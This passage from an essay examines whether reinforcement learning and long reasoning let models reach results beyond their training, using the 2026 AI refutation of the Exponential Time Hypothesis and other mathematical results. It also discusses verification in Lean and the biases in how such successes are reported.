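### From small models to the largest

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many used 8 billion or fewer. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a base model with a trillion parameters, at first by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 89%, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 72% despite more training steps.

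Pass@1024 rose early in the large model's training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers ways of reasoning that were latent in the base model and then sharpens them. If so, both sides of the argument are partly right, and small experiments that showed only a decline may have missed the early phase. But the researchers also raised the response limit from 4,000 tokens to 64,000 during this stage, so some of the early rise may have come from more responses finishing within the limit, as in Yang's results.

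Tang and colleagues also describe pretraining as "a rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning cannot exceed. A plateau in one run on maths problems is weak evidence for such a general limit. The plateau could also come from the training problems, or from the 64,000-token window, which the researchers list among the constraints. And if we judge by whole solutions, the fifty-step example shows how training could exceed such a bound without adding knowledge.

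Some of the small-model results should carry over to the leading companies' models, because a model of any size gets no reward on a problem if it never samples a correct solution. But larger models succeed occasionally on more problems, and companies can afford longer runs, bigger groups of samples and more varied tasks. Their models also train as agents that run programs and read the results, which gives them information the base model didn't have. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger-scale training and this kind of interaction might overcome the limits they found. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on these systems, because the companies don't release the base models.

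Competition maths is also becoming too easy to settle the question. On the 2026 AIME, most of the leading models that Tang and colleagues list score between 94% and 98% on a single attempt, so allowing a thousand attempts could raise their scores very little. A better test would take a base model that always fails at long tasks made of familiar steps, train it on shorter tasks, and check whether it can then do the long ones.

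## Have models reached results that contradict what their training text assumed?

Models have reached such results, at least in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems refuted two conjectures that most specialists had believed, one about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve and one about distances between points in the plane. Other famous results of the year, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came out the way mathematicians expected. The two refutations are good evidence that a model can reach a conclusion its training text treats as false, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens or how much of it is due to longer reasoning.

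### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, but it isn't necessary to try them all. In August 2026 *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the problem, listed the record as roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, which is about 400 billion for 100 switches. The number of steps still grows exponentially, since 1.307ⁿ is about 2^(0.386n).

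In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If the hypothesis were true, researchers could keep lowering the exponent's constant from 0.386 but could never reach zero.

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted its own within a day. Leaving out a factor that makes little difference, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

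2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no constant c can work. This ratio shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.02 when n is 2^1,048,576.

The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with this running time tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), which no computer could store. The models' result is consistent with everything people had observed about solving such puzzles, but it contradicts an extrapolation from that experience to puzzles of unlimited size.

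### Assuming a hypothesis and believing it

Hundreds of results in theoretical computer science assume ETH, but many of them say only that if ETH is true, then some problem is hard. For example, if ETH is true, then checking every group of k people is close to the best way to find k mutual friends in a large social network. That theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard. The problem may be hard anyway, as Computational Complexity points out.

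The number of papers that assume ETH is therefore weak evidence that researchers believed it, and direct reports of opinion are better. The World Economic Forum's *What are the limits of computer science?* (2015) reports that most complexity researchers assumed that a stronger version of the hypothesis, which implies ETH, was true. Fortnow was more guarded in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), writing that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. Impagliazzo called the refutation of ETH a shock. He told Science that most researchers had expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to be disproved first, as *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports.

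The literature did contain some warnings about related assumptions. In 2024, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that two other conjectures, one about the algebra of large arrays of numbers and one about the difficulty of a covering problem, can't both be true. Their paper is cited in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A model trained on this literature would have learned that most experts believed ETH and that conjectures of this sort sometimes fail.

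### How the models found it

An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October. According to Anthropic, the model wrote 14 million tokens and had no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Fourteen million tokens is more than 200 times the 64,000-token limit that Tang and colleagues used when training their trillion-parameter model. In its statement, Anthropic did not say whether the tokens came from one line of reasoning or from many agents combined, or how many earlier attempts had failed.

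*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes OpenAI's manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to check and explain the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, and none of them was paid. Xu Yue (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reported for China Science Daily that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, so the idea was evidently simple enough to restate in a couple of days once people knew it existed.

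Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The check matters more for a surprising result than for an expected one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of ETH, and that a model writes a convincing refutation ten times as often when a hypothesis is false as when it is true. Seeing such a refutation should move a reader's odds to 9 to 10, which is close to even. If a refutation that passes a Lean check is a million times as likely when ETH is false as when it is true, the odds in favour of ETH fall to 9 to 1,000,000.

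Volunteers reran both Lean proofs with independent checkers, and in early November outside researchers extended them to the standard mathematical definition of a computer. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but Szeider confirmed that this bound also refutes ETH.

A checker may also help a model keep an answer that looks like a mistake, because the model can check each step. The models that dismissed a puzzle's altered condition as a typo had no such check. It isn't known whether either company's model used Lean during its search or only afterwards.

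Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. If so, a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation. But the two companies' models presumably learned from much the same papers, so their agreement is less impressive than agreement between two unrelated researchers.

### A belief that discouraged people from looking

Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly 2n such pairs. A better choice of spacing gives somewhat more, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than that.

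The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people made little progress because they believed the conjecture, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model used known mathematical tools, though apparently nobody had applied them to this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said it hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Familiar steps led to an unexpected conclusion here, as they do in the algebra that leads to 5 cents.

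Reasoning is also easiest to separate from other causes in this case. OpenAI says a general-purpose reasoning model produced the proof, and that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or connected it to a system for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one.

A model can refute a conjecture without doubting it. A person who believes a conjecture may spend years trying to prove it, but a company can tell half its agents to prove it and the other half to disprove it, so some will look for a disproof even if they have no doubts. With ETH, even that instruction may have been unnecessary. Finding a faster 3-SAT algorithm is an ordinary research goal with decades of papers behind it, and a fast enough algorithm refutes the hypothesis whatever its discoverer believed.

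### New proofs of expected results

| Problem | What researchers had thought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | probably true | false |
| Unit distance conjecture | probably true | false |
| Riemann hypothesis | almost certainly true | true |
| Unique Games Conjecture | plausible, but less certain | true |
| Speed of matrix multiplication | further improvement possible | improved |

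The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

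Suppose a model's immediate answer had given a probability of 0.95 that the Riemann hypothesis is true and 0.10 that ETH is false (both figures are invented). The surprisal of the Riemann result would then be only 0.07 bits, and that of the ETH result 3.3 bits, slightly more than the 2.7 bits for the price of the ball. Any novelty in the Riemann result is therefore in the proof, and until people understand the argument, they can't tell whether it contains new ideas or an enormous number of familiar steps.

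How the model reached its result is clearer for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where each rule links two variables and the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. In 2016 Computational Complexity listed it among the assumptions that nobody could be completely confident in. OpenAI published a proof, checked in Lean, in October 2026. Scott Aaronson's blog post about it quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The model seems to have found a new way to prove something that many researchers already relied on.

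Faster matrix multiplication was an expected kind of progress. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. By 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many suspect it can reach 2. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release reduced it to 2.25. That is a large improvement, but researchers had been lowering the exponent for half a century.

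### What the successes leave out

The same release contained 722 manuscripts, which solved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity adds that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700 problems. This overall rate doesn't show whether the model failed more often when the experts were wrong.

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 conjectures, and experts are wrong about 100 of them. If the model solves 8% of each group, it produces 72 expected results and 8 surprises. A second model, strongly drawn towards what experts believe, might also solve 8% of the 900 but only 2% of the 100, producing 72 expected results and 2 surprises. Either model would make headlines if it overturned a famous conjecture, so the headlines wouldn't show which kind of model it was. Even with complete records, comparing the two rates would need care, because a counterexample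 may be easier to find than a proof.

The choice of problems is another source of bias. Scientific American reports that companies search the mathematical literature for open problems that their models can solve. In the same article, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that a reputation for difficulty can keep people away from a problem, and he expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard ones. If he is right, some of these successes come from working on problems that people had neglected, which doesn't require a model to reason its way out of a strong prior.

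The amount of computation can also be huge. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If every agent ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. A result like this can't show whether long chains of thought, many parallel attempts or the selection of the best ones made the difference, or whether a base model could have found the same proof with enough attempts.

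Mathematics is also an unusually good field for reaching conclusions that contradict the consensus, because reasoning can settle the answer without new information, as it can with the price of the ball, and a checker can confirm the result. Neither is generally true in medicine or politics.

In a proper test, researchers would choose many conjectures that were open when the model was trained and record the model's immediate probability for each. The model would then try to prove and disprove each conjecture with equal effort, at budgets of, say, 14,000, 140,000, 1.4 million and 14 million tokens, and the researchers would count every failure. If larger budgets increased the share of results that contradicted the immediate answer, on problems of similar difficulty, that would be direct evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. ETH can no longer be used to test new models, because their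 training text will include its refutation and they will be able to answer "false" immediately.
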